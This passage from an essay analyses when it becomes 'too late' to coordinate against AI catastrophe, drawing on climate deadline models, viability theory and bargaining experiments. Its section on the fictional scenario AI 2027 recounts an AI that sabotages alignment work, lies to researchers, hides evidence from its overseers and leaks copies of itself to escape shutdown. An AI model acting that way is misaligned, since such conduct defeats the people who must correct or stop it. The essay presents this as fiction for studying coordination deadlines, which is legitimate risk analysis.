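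This makes "it is too late" harder to defend than it sounds, because it means that nothing works today and that nothing will work later. Even a good argument that no treaty is possible this year supports only the first of these claims.

Chances can return on the other readings too. Countries that can't check on each other today may be able to once someone invents a reliable way to monitor data centres. Two comments on Kokotajlo's post describe opposing trends. According to one, people can steer a little now but will be able to steer less and less, until only a miracle would help. The other predicts that people, who now can't see what to do, will come to know more and be able to do more. Both may be right, since people can learn what they should do while losing the time to do it. Which effect is larger may depend on the action. Research becomes less useful as the time left for it shrinks,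 whereas an emergency shutdown may become easier to organise once the danger is obvious.

### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings that depend on one committee vote. It is a convenient test because, unlike with real events, the reader knows what would have happened either way.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. In August 2027 China approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Adding random noise to copies of the system makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest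 that it often processes ideas about takeover and deception when its tasks don't require it. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but all the evidence is circumstantial.

In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The American government sets up a committee with OpenBrain's leaders to oversee the company, and the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

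AI 2027 has two endings, which depend on how two members of an AI company's oversight committee vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in mid-2030 AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then cut the link that lets copies of the company's AI, Agent-4, share memories. They question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

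If the committee votes to continue, that vote is a good candidate for the first-missed point. Slowing down required six of the ten members to agree, the committee had the power to do it, and in the other ending it works. After the vote to continue, events continue until humanity is extinct. The failed overtures in August are a weaker candidate, because the committee could still have chosen either option two months later.

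In *AI 2027*, coordination is still possible after the October vote. In November, China's leader is frightened enough to offer unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. By then Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to serve its own interests, is already running inside OpenBrain. A treaty that only halted new development would have left it running, so OpenBrain would also have had to shut it down. In December people could still probably "pull the plug" if they tried, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. On that account, the window for coordination closes at the end of December, less than three months after the October vote.

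Other readings of "feasible" give other dates. One commenter on Alfour's essay placed the point of no return at the October vote, arguing that it comes when even the people in charge can no longer discover that a system is misaligned or act on the discovery. This fits the political reading well, because a forecaster would not have expected the committee to act after the vote, when Agent-5 makes sure it sees only reassuring evidence.

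The physical reading gives a later date than December. Humans still have the advantage in physical force, including nuclear weapons, so Agent-5 avoids an open confrontation. It is only in late 2029, when robot factories have spread around the world, that everyone knows the AI systems would win a fight. In 2028 people might still have been able to destroy the data centres, but those with the power to do it trusted the AI systems and had stopped listening to anyone who didn't.

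AI Futures Project's follow-up story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes the date again. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may shut it down, and in early October it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Later that month the president orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy, but the order comes too late to get rid of Agent-4, which spreads to servers around the world. In both stories a leaked memo alerts the public in October, and the Americans in charge have the power to shut Agent-4 down. The stories differ in how Agent-4 responds to the threat of a shutdown, and nobody at OpenBrain can see that response in time. The last point at which coordination is possible can therefore pass without anyone noticing.

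All these dates are invented. According to AI Futures Project, when it published the original scenario, its team thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, but its median forecast was not 2027. The vote helps separate the two definitions but is not evidence about when either point will come.

### A calculated deadline for climate policy

Climate researchers have calculated a point of this kind with a model. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) asked how late the world could start cutting emissions ambitiously and still keep warming in 2100 below a chosen limit. The figures below are for a limit of 2°C above the 1861–1880 average.

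They first built a simple model of how emissions change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and how this changes the temperature. They fitted it to the results of a large group of detailed climate models. Those models disagree, so the researchers added random variation of about the same size as the disagreement. Each path of emissions then led to a range of possible temperatures in 2100, and the researchers could count how many simulated futures stayed below 2°C. Their main criterion was a 67% chance of staying below 2°C, and the point of no return is the first starting year for which the chance is lower.

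In the model, emissions grow by 1% a year until action begins. From then on, the share of energy from renewables, which was 14% in 2015, rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year. The share of fossil emissions captured and stored rises at the same rate. "Moderate" action means two points a year, which takes 43 years to replace fossil fuels completely. "Fast" action means five points a year and takes about 17 years. The model also includes an extreme case in which all emissions stop at once, as the limit of what is physically possible.

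| Chance of staying below 2°C | 50% | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emissions stop at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |
| Fast action | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Moderate action | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |

With the 67% criterion, the last date to start is 2035 for moderate action and 2045 for fast action. If people will accept only a 5% risk of failure, moderate action has to start by 2022. The dates in the table range from 2022 to 2056, although the goal and the climate model are the same throughout. Small changes to most of the model's physical constants moved the date by at most four years, so the speed of action and the accepted risk often mattered more than the uncertainty about any one constant.

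Aengenheyster and colleagues say that the date depends on how aggressive an action one considers feasible. They also describe an earlier calculation by Stocker (2013), who found that the 2°C target would become unachievable after 2017 if emissions fell by 5% a year once action began. The two deadlines are decades apart, but they are not strictly comparable because Stocker used a different kind of model and left out the uncertainty.

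Even "moderate" action was much faster than what the world was doing. The renewable share had risen from 13.55% in 2005 to just 14% in 2015. Anyone who thought only that pace was feasible would have concluded that the 2°C target was already lost. Adding technology that removes large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air would have moved the main date from 2035 to 2042, if it could be built at that scale.

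These estimates start from mid-2010s emissions and energy figures, so they are not current deadlines. Even taken at face value, they would not settle whether it is too late now, because only two of the four dates for moderate action had arrived by 2026.

#### Why the probability matters

When influence declines steadily, Kokotajlo's definition gives a date that keeps receding. A fixed criterion, such as a 67% chance of success, avoids this because even a chance that falls smoothly drops below 67% in a particular year.

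The disadvantage is that nothing special has to happen in that year. In the climate model, moderate action that starts in 2040, five years after the "point of no return", still has a 47% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. By then it is too late for a two-in-three chance, but giving up would be a serious mistake.

The climate calculation also relies on every year of delay lowering the chance of success. Aengenheyster and colleagues look for the earliest start that fails, whereas the last-possible point is the latest start that works. The two coincide if the chance only falls, but in the treaty example they were six years apart because the chance recovered. A calculation for AI that stopped at the first failure could therefore put the point of no return too early.

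No model of AI risk has as much evidence behind it as the climate model, so any probability of preventing an AI catastrophe is largely a matter of judgement, but it should still be included. A 67% standard may be tolerable for a temperature target, but for human extinction it would mean accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Most people would want a much stricter standard, but a strict standard may have no last possible point at all. In the climate model, no starting date for moderate action gave a 90% chance of staying below 1.5°C without removing carbon dioxide from the air. Similarly, if the best joint action on AI still left a 15% risk of catastrophe, humanity could never have met a 95% standard. Acting would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 60% to 15%.

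## Both definitions in one model

Climate science has close counterparts to both meanings of "too late". *Target Atmospheric CO2* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2008) defines them in terms of climate forcing, a change in the planet's energy balance such as the one extra carbon dioxide causes. The *tipping level* is the amount of forcing that, if it lasts long enough, brings about a particular consequence, such as the loss of an ice sheet. The *point of no return* is a climate state beyond which that consequence is inevitable, even if people then reduce the forcing.

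### Going over the limit for a while

The world can go above the tipping level for a time without reaching the point of no return, because the oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. In a climate model that Hansen and colleagues used, about a third of the response to a new forcing comes within a few years and half within about 25 years, but three-quarters takes 250 years. An ice sheet still survives if people bring the forcing back below the tipping level before the sheet starts to break up irreversibly.

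Hansen and colleagues thought the world already needed to do this in 2008. The air then contained 385 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and they proposed a first target of 350. They calculated that even if the world phased out coal emissions by 2030, the concentration would stay above 350 for more than two centuries. Planting forests and storing carbon in soil could shorten that to about 100 years. They thought that after several centuries heat would have gone so deep into the ocean that the world would be unlikely to recover without dramatic effects, but they did not claim to know that a century was short enough.

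They found the tipping level easier to estimate than the point of no return. Earth's past shows how the climate eventually settles under a given forcing. The point of no return depends on how quickly ice breaks up, and the models of the time predicted slower changes than scientists were observing.

Later mathematical work supports the idea of a safe overshoot. In *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017), Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber studied systems in which a runaway feedback starts once some cause exceeds a threshold. The feedback takes time to build up, so a short crossing does no lasting harm. The safe time is inversely proportional to the square root of the greatest excess. If a system can survive 40 years at up to one unit above its threshold, it can survive 20 years at up to four. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node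 bifurcations* (2024) reports that for large overshoots the safe time falls faster than this. At the steepest rate it gives, the 20 years in this example would be 10.

Ritchie and colleagues' formula holds only if the cause changes slowly enough, and using it requires measurements of the system near its threshold. It makes Hansen's claim plausible but does not give a safe period for any particular ice sheet, let alone for AI.

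Hansen (2026) still keeps the two ideas apart in *Runaway Climate*, where he defends his choice of terms. He recalls calling the danger of rapid ice sheet collapse a "tipping point" in 2005. Other scientists now use that phrase for many changes that people could reverse, so he prefers "point of no return" for the moment when the collapse becomes unavoidable. He adds that the climate's delayed response leaves time to prevent it.

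Being above the tipping level is similar to being past the first-missed point, because in both cases disaster follows if nothing changes. But people can bring the forcing back below the tipping level, whereas they can't undo a missed summit and can only change what happens next. We also can't tell from a forcing above the tipping level whether anyone had a chance to keep it lower.

### The shelter and the manageable region

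Viability theory, a branch of mathematics about keeping a system within acceptable limits, can express both ideas in the same terms. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) builds on it to describe humanity's choices about the Earth system. The paper also compares humanity to the crew of a boat. In one quiet pool, the boat stays in the sun even if nobody rows. In other places it stays in the sun only if the crew rows, and in the rapids the current is too strong for rowing to help.

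Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, give definitions that need only a few symbols:

- *x* is the state of the system at a given moment. For the boat, it would include its position.
- *X⁺* is the set of acceptable states, such as all the sunny places on the river.
- *u* is a control, meaning something people can do to influence the system, and *U* is the set of all the controls they have.
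- *u₀* is the default control, which is what people do if they go on as they are. It belongs to *U*.
- d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*) is the rule by which the system changes. The rate of change d*x*/d*t* depends, through some function *f*, on the present state and on what people are doing.

For any set of controls *C*, let Viab(*C*, *X⁺*) be the set of starting states from which people can keep the system in *X⁺* forever, using only controls in *C*. They may switch between those controls as they go. The two regions are then:

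*S* = Viab({*u₀*}, *X⁺*)

*M* = Viab(*U*, *X⁺*)

*S* is the *shelter*. The curly brackets mean that only the default control is allowed, so in the shelter things stay acceptable if people carry on as they are. *M* is the *manageable region*, where things stay acceptable if people choose the right actions from all those available to them. Since carrying on is one of those actions, every state in the shelter is also in the manageable region.

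Heitzig and colleagues describe two technologies that produce the same good, such as electricity, one dirty and one clean. Each gets cheaper as producers gain experience with it, so without any policy the one with more past production takes over the market. The aim is to keep dirty production below some limit, and the only available policy is a subsidy that halves the cost of the clean technology. If the clean technology is far enough ahead, dirty production stays below the limit without a subsidy, and the economy is in the shelter. If the clean technology is somewhat behind, the economy is outside the shelter, but the subsidy can still keep dirty production below the limit, and it can end once the clean technology is far enough ahead. If the clean technology starts too far behind, the dirty one takes over the market even with the subsidy.

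Leaving the shelter therefore resembles passing the first-missed point, and leaving the manageable region resembles passing the last-possible point. For some goals the second match is only approximate. In the electricity example, the subsidy would eventually work from some states, but only after a period above the limit. These states are outside *M*, although it isn't too late to recover. No such states exist when the unacceptable outcome is extinction or a permanent loss of control, because recovery from either is impossible.

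The first match is weak for a different reason, because a system can be outside the shelter without anyone having missed an opportunity. The dirty technology may be ahead simply because people invented it first. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that humanity "may not yet be in" a shelter at all, in which case it has never left one. By definition, a system that starts in the shelter stays there forever under the default, so it can leave only through an outside shock, a deliberate step or a change in the default itself. If a collision in space knocks an asteroid onto a course for Earth, humanity leaves the shelter without having missed an opportunity.

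It is harder to leave the manageable region, *M*, without missing a chance to stay in it. From every state in *M*, some course of action would keep the system there, so unless there is a shock or people lose some of their controls, the system can leave only if they take a different course. The missed chance is not necessarily a missed coordination, since the right course may have needed only one actor.

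Nobody could draw these regions for AI in the real world. Even for climate models, working out the boundaries becomes laborious once a system has more than two dimensions, as van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues point out in *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (2017). The definitions are more useful for checking an argument, and a small invented example is enough for that.

### Four summits

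Suppose AI development will cause a catastrophe in year 10 unless governments halt it. They know about the danger from the start, hold summits in years 1, 3, 5 and 8, and could agree on a halt at any of them. AI keeps spreading, so there is more to shut down each year. A halt agreed in year *t* takes effect 1 + 0.5*t* years later, in year 1 + 1.5*t*. It prevents the catastrophe if that is no later than year 10.

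| Summit | Delay | Halt takes effect | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.5 years | Year 2.5 | Yes |
| Year 3 | 2.5 years | Year 5.5 | Yes |
| Year 5 | 3.5 years | Year 8.5 | Yes |
| Year 8 | 5 years | Year 13 | No |

Suppose that by default the governments attend every summit and agree on nothing. The first-missed point is then year 1, because a halt was available and would have worked, and after that summit fails the governments are heading for catastrophe. The last useful summit is in year 5. The governments meet again two years before the catastrophe, but an agreement made then would come into force three years after the catastrophe.

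Setting 1 + 1.5*t* equal to 10 gives *t* = 6, so the governments could still start a halt at an emergency meeting held any time up to year 6. The last-possible point is therefore year 6 if such a meeting counts as feasible, and year 5 otherwise. The same occasions have to count when dating both points, so if the governments could have held an emergency meeting on any day from the beginning, the first-missed point also moves, to the first day on which they could have met and didn't.

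The example also fits the two regions if the state includes the date and any halt already agreed. Heitzig and colleagues recommend this treatment for systems that depend on time or respond slowly. At the start of year 0, the world is already outside the shelter because its default path ends in catastrophe, but no summit has taken place yet, so nobody has missed one. If only summits count, the world stays in the manageable region until the year 5 summit fails. The next five years may still look normal. If the governments instead agree on a halt in year 3, and it lasts without further effort, the agreement puts the world in the shelter, even though AI development continues until the middle of year 5.

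### Changing the dates

The two points respond to different changes in the example.

| Version | First-missed point | Last useful summit | Useful summits left after the first fatal miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Year 1 | Year 5 | 2 |
| Delay of 1 + *t* years | Year 1 | Year 3 | 1 |
| Catastrophe in year 13 | Year 1 | Year 8 | 3 |
| Law abandoned in year 3 | Year 3 | Year 5 | 1 |

#### A slower halt

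If a halt takes 1 + *t* years, the summits in years 1 and 3 would produce halts in years 3 and 7, but a halt agreed in year 5 would take effect in year 11, a year after the catastrophe. The governments lose their last useful summit because implementation is slower, even though they meet as often as before and the catastrophe comes no sooner.

Delays of this kind can make a large difference in real calculations. Van Zalinge and colleagues dated the climate's point of no return in much the same way as Aengenheyster and colleagues, but required a 90% chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. For an intermediate scenario, the date was 2055 if people could control the concentration of carbon dioxide directly, but 2026 if they could control only emissions. The second date is earlier mainly because the concentration keeps rising for a while after emissions start to fall. Van Zalinge and colleagues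 warn against giving much weight to the exact years, because their climate model is highly simplified, but a difference of almost three decades is hard to attribute to small errors in the dates.

In the scenario with the lowest emissions, the world stays below 2°C without any extra action, so the model has no point of no return for it. In terms of viability theory, that scenario starts in the shelter.

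The oceans respond slowly in Hansen's account, which gives people time between causing a danger and suffering its effects. But a slow response by governments, or by the carbon cycle after they act, uses up that time.

#### A later catastrophe

If the catastrophe comes in year 13, a halt agreed in year 8 takes effect just in time. The latest possible start moves from year 6 to year 8, which gives the governments one more summit. They get only two extra years to decide, even though the catastrophe comes three years later, because a halt agreed later needs longer to take effect.

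The governments might also gain nothing from the postponement. If the catastrophe came in year 12, the latest possible start would be a third of the way through year 7. They have no summit between year 5 and year 8, so the last useful one would still be in year 5. To benefit, they would have to call another meeting or bring the year 8 summit forward.

In both versions, the first-missed point stays in year 1, because a halt agreed then would still have worked, and the governments are still heading for catastrophe once they fail to agree on one.

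The example is too simple because it fixes the date of the catastrophe regardless of what people do before they agree on a halt. Their actions in the meantime can bring the last-possible point closer. In van Zalinge and colleagues' highest-emissions scenario, the point of no return was in 2022, seven years earlier than in a scenario with more moderate emissions. Racing to develop AI during negotiations may similarly leave less time to negotiate.

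#### A law that goes away

Suppose the dates are the original ones, but a law already in force would stop AI development in year 9. When the summit in year 1 fails, the world is still safe by default because of the law. Governments repeal the law in year 3, shortly before that year's summit, which also fails. The first-missed point is now year 3, while the last useful summit is still in year 5. Dating the first-missed point to year 3 treats announced policy as the default path. A forecaster who foresaw the repeal would still choose year 1.

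The order of events within year 3 affects when the first-missed point occurs. Suppose the summit fails first, and a court strikes down the law a month later. The failed summit is harmless when it happens because the law is still in force. The court's decision takes the world out of the shelter, but it isn't a missed coordination. The first fatal miss comes only at the year 5 summit, which is also the last useful one. For almost two years before that, catastrophe is the default path even though the first-missed point is still in the future.

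### Why the first-missed point never comes second

The first-missed point came before the last useful summit in all four versions in the table. The two can fall on the same date, as they did after the court's decision, but the first-missed point cannot fall later.

Suppose the actors miss every opportunity, and call the last one *L*. At *L*, they could have taken a coordinated action that would have prevented the catastrophe. After they miss it, nothing they can do will prevent the catastrophe, including continuing as they are, so the default path after *L* ends in catastrophe. *L* therefore meets all three conditions for a fatal miss. The first-missed point is the earliest opportunity that meets them, so it is either *L* or an earlier one.

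If no available course of action works, the default course doesn't work either. The same argument puts the shelter inside the manageable region.

This assumes that the actors can actually follow the default path. Governments could announce that they will halt development overnight in year 9, but a halt takes years to carry out. Treating that announcement as the default path would make the world look safe after year 5, even though no feasible action could still save it.

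The proof also requires *L* to be the last chance of any kind, which a summit may not be. Suppose the law is still in force when the year 5 summit fails, but disappears in year 7. No failed summit was fatal when it happened, because the law would have stopped development, and the year 8 summit is too late. If keeping the law required several governments to cooperate, their failure to keep it in year 7 is both the first fatal miss and the last one. If a single court struck the law down, there is no first-missed point, because no missed coordination was fatal at the time.

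When the proof does apply, the two dates coincide only if every opportunity before *L* left the world safe by default. This can happen because there was only one opportunity. In the original example, if the catastrophe comes in year 5, a halt agreed in year 1 works but one agreed in year 3 takes effect half a year too late, so year 1 is both the first and the last chance. A protection such as the law can also make the dates coincide by keeping earlier failures harmless until the final summit.

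### Inside the remaining window

In the original example, the remaining window runs from year 1 to year 5 and contains two more useful summits. Its length in years can be misleading. Just after the year 3 summit fails, almost two years remain, but the governments have only one more chance to coordinate. If they could hold emergency meetings, they would have many chances in that time.

The actions left in the window may also differ in what they achieve. Heitzig and colleagues describe two relevant kinds of state outside the shelter. In a *glade*, people can return to the shelter without leaving acceptable limits. In a *backwater*, they can never reach the shelter, but they can avoid disaster for as long as they keep making an effort. Their example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which humanity has irreversibly changed the ecosystem and must from then on control nature in its smallest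 details.

If the catastrophe is permanent, every state in the manageable region but outside the shelter is one or the other. The framework has another category, for states from which people can reach the shelter only by passing through unacceptable conditions, but it is empty here because people cannot recover from a permanent catastrophe such as extinction.

The boundary between a glade and a backwater can create another deadline inside the window. Heitzig and colleagues raise this possibility for energy policy, where temporary regulation might change the economy enough that governments could later deregulate the market. They ask how long governments can wait before only permanent regulation would work. In the summit example, suppose a halt agreed by year 3 gives researchers time to make AI safe, after which the halt can end. By year 5, dangerous systems have spread so widely that governments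 can only contain them, which requires renewing the halt every year. The year 5 summit could still prevent the catastrophe, but year 3 was the last chance to become safe without repeated coordination. Even if each renewal had a 99% chance of success, the chance that a hundred in a row would succeed is about 37%.

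## What each definition implies for urgency

In the example of the four summits, the governments can tell from passing the first-missed point in year 1 that they must change course, and the last-possible point is their deadline for doing so.

### Two arguments for acting

Someone who believes that humanity has passed the first-missed point can argue like this:

1. If the actors go on as they are, catastrophe will follow.
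2. Some coordinated action can still prevent it.
3. Preventing it is worth the cost of that action.
4. Therefore the actors should change course.

Premise 1 follows from the definition, but premise 2 doesn't. Humanity could have passed both the first missed and the last possible chance to coordinate, so anyone making this argument needs separate evidence that coordination is still possible.

The first-missed point doesn't set a deadline for acting. There is still a good case for acting now, because the actors can no longer rely on the default path. If they delay, they are betting that they will do later what they have just failed to do, which is a bad bet if they don't know how much time they have left. But this argument depends on how delay affects the chance of success, which the first-missed point doesn't specify.

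The argument from the last-possible point does contain a date:

1. No coordinated action that starts after date *D* will prevent the catastrophe.
2. The actors need a period *P* to get ready.
3. Preventing the catastrophe is worth the cost.
4. Therefore they should start getting ready by *D* − *P*.

If the last useful summit is in year 5 and a treaty takes three years to draft, drafting has to start by year 2. If drafting counts as part of the coordinated action, the last possible point is year 2 itself. Either definition works, as long as one doesn't subtract the three years again from year 2. A distant deadline can be more urgent than a near one if the work takes long enough. A 29-year task due in year 30 has to start by year 1, a year earlier than the treaty drafting.

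### Hearing "passed" as "hopeless"

The argument from the first-missed point goes wrong if people drop premise 2. They hear that humanity has passed a point of no return, take this to mean that nothing will help, and stop trying. Their inaction then keeps the world on the default path.

Skrimshire (2009), in *Points of No Return*, objected to a related assumption about climate change, that one's actions are meaningless "unless this happens by this time". He suspected that the media encouraged this assumption by repeating how final points of no return are, and he wanted people to think about political action beyond the thresholds. That advice is easier to follow for climate change than for extinction, because a world that misses a 2°C target can still choose between 2.1°C and 3°C, while extinction leaves nothing to salvage. But someone who fears extinction is rarely certain that the last chance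 has gone, and even a small remaining chance of preventing it could justify a great deal of effort.

### Waiting for the last moment

A known last-possible point has the opposite drawback, because it tells people how long they can safely do nothing. If the crew of the boat knows that four rowers can still reach the bank if they start by 12:40, they may see no reason to start at 12:10. But an oar might break during the wait, and each of them may use the spare half hour to hold out for an easier seat.

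Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) studied this kind of holding out in a series of bargaining experiments. Pairs of anonymous players at linked computers had a few minutes to agree on how to divide the chances of winning a prize. If they ran out of time, neither got anything. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds, a pattern economists call the deadline effect. Changing the experimental conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

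Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, explained why people delay agreement until a deadline by their optimism. In his model, two people have to divide a dollar before a deadline. Whoever makes the final offer can take almost all of it, since the other will get nothing by refusing. If each believes he has an 80% chance of making that offer, each expects about 80 cents from waiting. No division of the dollar gives both that much, so they wait, even if the delay costs them up to three-eighths of the dollar's value. If both were certain of making the final offer, they could lose up to half.

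Yildiz also found that a random deadline can prevent last-minute deals. A negotiator who waits for the final moment will probably miss it, because he doesn't know when it is. In the model, the two negotiators then agree almost at once, provided that they can make offers often and that bargaining power can shift quickly between them. Yildiz advised negotiators who want to avoid such deals to tie the deadline to an unpredictable event outside their control.

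Uncertainty about the last possible point wouldn't necessarily make states negotiate faster. Yildiz warned that the deadline effect can persist under a random deadline if bargaining power changes slowly. A country's lead in AI probably doesn't change from one day to the next, and summits are rare. In the model of *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), rational negotiators still pretend to be stubborn and risk missing the deadline even when they don't know when it is.

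### When nobody knows the deadline

Suppose the last-possible point is equally likely to fall at the end of any of the next five years. Governments can act at the start of any year, and an action that starts before that point always works.

| Governments act at the start of | Chance of being in time | Risk that the chance closes at the end of that year, if it is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 1/5 |
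| Year 2 | 80% | 1/4 |
| Year 3 | 60% | 1/3 |
| Year 4 | 40% | 1/2 |
| Year 5 | 20% | 1 |

The governments lose 20% of their original chance with each year of waiting, but the risk in the right-hand column rises because fewer possible dates remain. If the chance is still open after three years, the next year of waiting is two and a half times as risky as the first, though a government may feel by then that the warnings were exaggerated.

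This depends on the assumption that the five dates are equally likely. If the chance to coordinate had a fixed 20% risk of closing every year, with no final date, the risk in the fourth year would still be 20% after three years with the chance still open. If most of the danger lay in the first two years, the risk would be lower by then.

#### What waiting can gain

Waiting is sometimes right, because people may learn something. Suppose there are two possible treaties, only one of which would work, and governments have the political strength to attempt only one. If they guess now, they have a 50% chance of success. Research would show them which treaty to choose, but each year of delay would lower that treaty's chance of success by 20 percentage points. If the research took one year, waiting would raise their chance to 80%. Two years would still be worthwhile, at 60%, but three years would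 leave them with 40%, and they would do better to guess now.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that an action would work if the governments took it now, and *q* the chance that it would work a year from now if the window is still open. In year 1, waiting is better only if 0.8*q* is greater than *p*, so research has to raise the chance of success by more than a quarter. In year 2 it has to raise it by more than a third, in year 3 by more than half, and in year 4 it has to more than double it. Nothing can justify waiting in year 5. If the action has an 80% chance of working in year 1, no discovery could make up for the delay, since *q* can't exceed 1.

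Governments might also wait because the danger may turn out not to be real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, a year of research would show whether it is, and a halt always works if it starts in time. Let the harm from a halt be 1 and the harm from a catastrophe be *L*.

- If the governments halt now, they pay 1 for certain.
- If they wait, there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. In that case they have a 20% chance of being too late and losing *L*, and an 80% chance of halting in time and paying 1. Their expected cost is 0.02*L* + 0.08.

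Waiting is better only if *L* is below 46. Few people would say that human extinction is less than 46 times as bad as a halt in AI development, so on these numbers the governments should halt now, even though there is a 90% chance that halting now is unnecessary.

The case for waiting is weaker still if they can lift the halt. If a one-year pause causes a loss of 0.1, they could pause during the research and accept the remaining loss of 0.9 only if the danger proves real. Their expected loss is then 0.19, and waiting without a pause has a lower expected loss only if *L* is below 5.5. This assumes that the research can continue during the pause, which may be false if researchers need more advanced systems to study.

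Governments can also prepare while they wait. If preparation takes two years and they begin at once, they can act at the start of year 3, with a 60% chance of being in time. Starting preparation a year later lowers this chance to 40%. They can research whether a halt is necessary during the two years of preparation without reducing their chance of being in time. Uncertainty about whether it is necessary can be a reason to postpone the halt, but it is a much weaker reason to postpone preparing for one.

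### Experiments with a catastrophe in the laboratory

So far the governments have acted as one. Experiments in which several people have to prevent a shared loss show how they might fail.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six. Each student had €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into their group's joint account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120 by the end, they all kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they would lose that money with a probability they knew from the start, which was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the other ten.

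A player who paid the fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if the group succeeded. Under the 10% risk, a player who paid nothing kept €36 on average even if the group failed, and none of the ten groups reached the target. Under the 50% risk, that average fell to €20, equal to what a player kept after paying a fair share in a successful group, and one group succeeded. Under the 90% risk, it fell to €4, so players did far better if they all paid their fair shares than if they gave up. Yet only five of the ten groups succeeded, and the other five narrowly missed.

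Those near misses are the most worrying result. The players knew the target, the deadline and the danger, and almost everyone had paid a lot, but they couldn't make agreements. Anna Dreber, a co-author of a commentary on the experiment, told IPS that the failed groups could learn and do better if they played again. Humanity wouldn't have that chance after a permanent catastrophe.

#### Known and uncertain thresholds

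In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let their players communicate. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

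The game had four versions, each played by ten groups. The required number of chips was either 150 or a number between 100 and 200 that a computerised wheel would pick after everyone had contributed. The loss was either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20.

| Threshold | Loss | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 chips |
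| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 chips |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 chips |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 chips |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference, but all 20 groups that faced uncertainty about the threshold failed. Sixteen of them contributed too little to have any chance of success, and the other four had at most a 20% chance.

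The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the players know the threshold is 150 chips, and the other nine have contributed 135. The tenth can buy the missing 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15, so she gains by doing it. If she knows only that the threshold is between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the risk of losing €15 by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to her, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. She is then back in a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip costs her €1 and returns 20 cents, although it is worth €2 to the group.

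When the students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and each of the two failures came from one student breaking a pledge. When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed, 82% contributed less than they had pledged. They also proposed higher targets than the students who knew the threshold, partly in the hope of getting others to contribute.

#### How much uncertainty is too much

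The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. The narrower the range of possible thresholds, the more each chip lowers the risk. With a €15 loss, an expensive chip pays for itself if the range is at most about 15.8 chips wide.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups were certain to avoid catastrophe and the other six had at least a 30% chance. All ten groups failed when it lay between 140 and 160, as did all ten when it lay between 135 and 165. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same sessions and are not an independent replication. The results for the narrower ranges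 are new and fit the prediction well.

Learning more about where a threshold lies might therefore help, but only if it narrows the range enough. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never reduce the uncertainty about climate thresholds to near zero. Barrett and Dannenberg also warned that early signs of an approaching threshold may come too late for people to do much about it. This weakens the case for waiting for better information, which is useful only if it arrives while people can still act on it.

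An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they know that a threshold exists somewhere than when they face only gradual harm. The groups that failed in 2012 still contributed nearly 80 chips on average, although the theory predicted they would contribute nothing.

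### From students to states and companies

None of these success rates is a forecast for governments, because the real problem is harder in several respects. The players had equal resources and small sums at stake, and they didn't answer to voters or shareholders. None of them disputed that the catastrophe was possible. The games also offered no prize for taking the greatest risk, whereas a company or state that races ahead in AI may hope to win one.

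Coordination may be easier in other respects. States can negotiate for years, inspect each other and punish cheating. A halt might also depend on only a few leading developers, and two or three actors can watch each other more closely than ten can.

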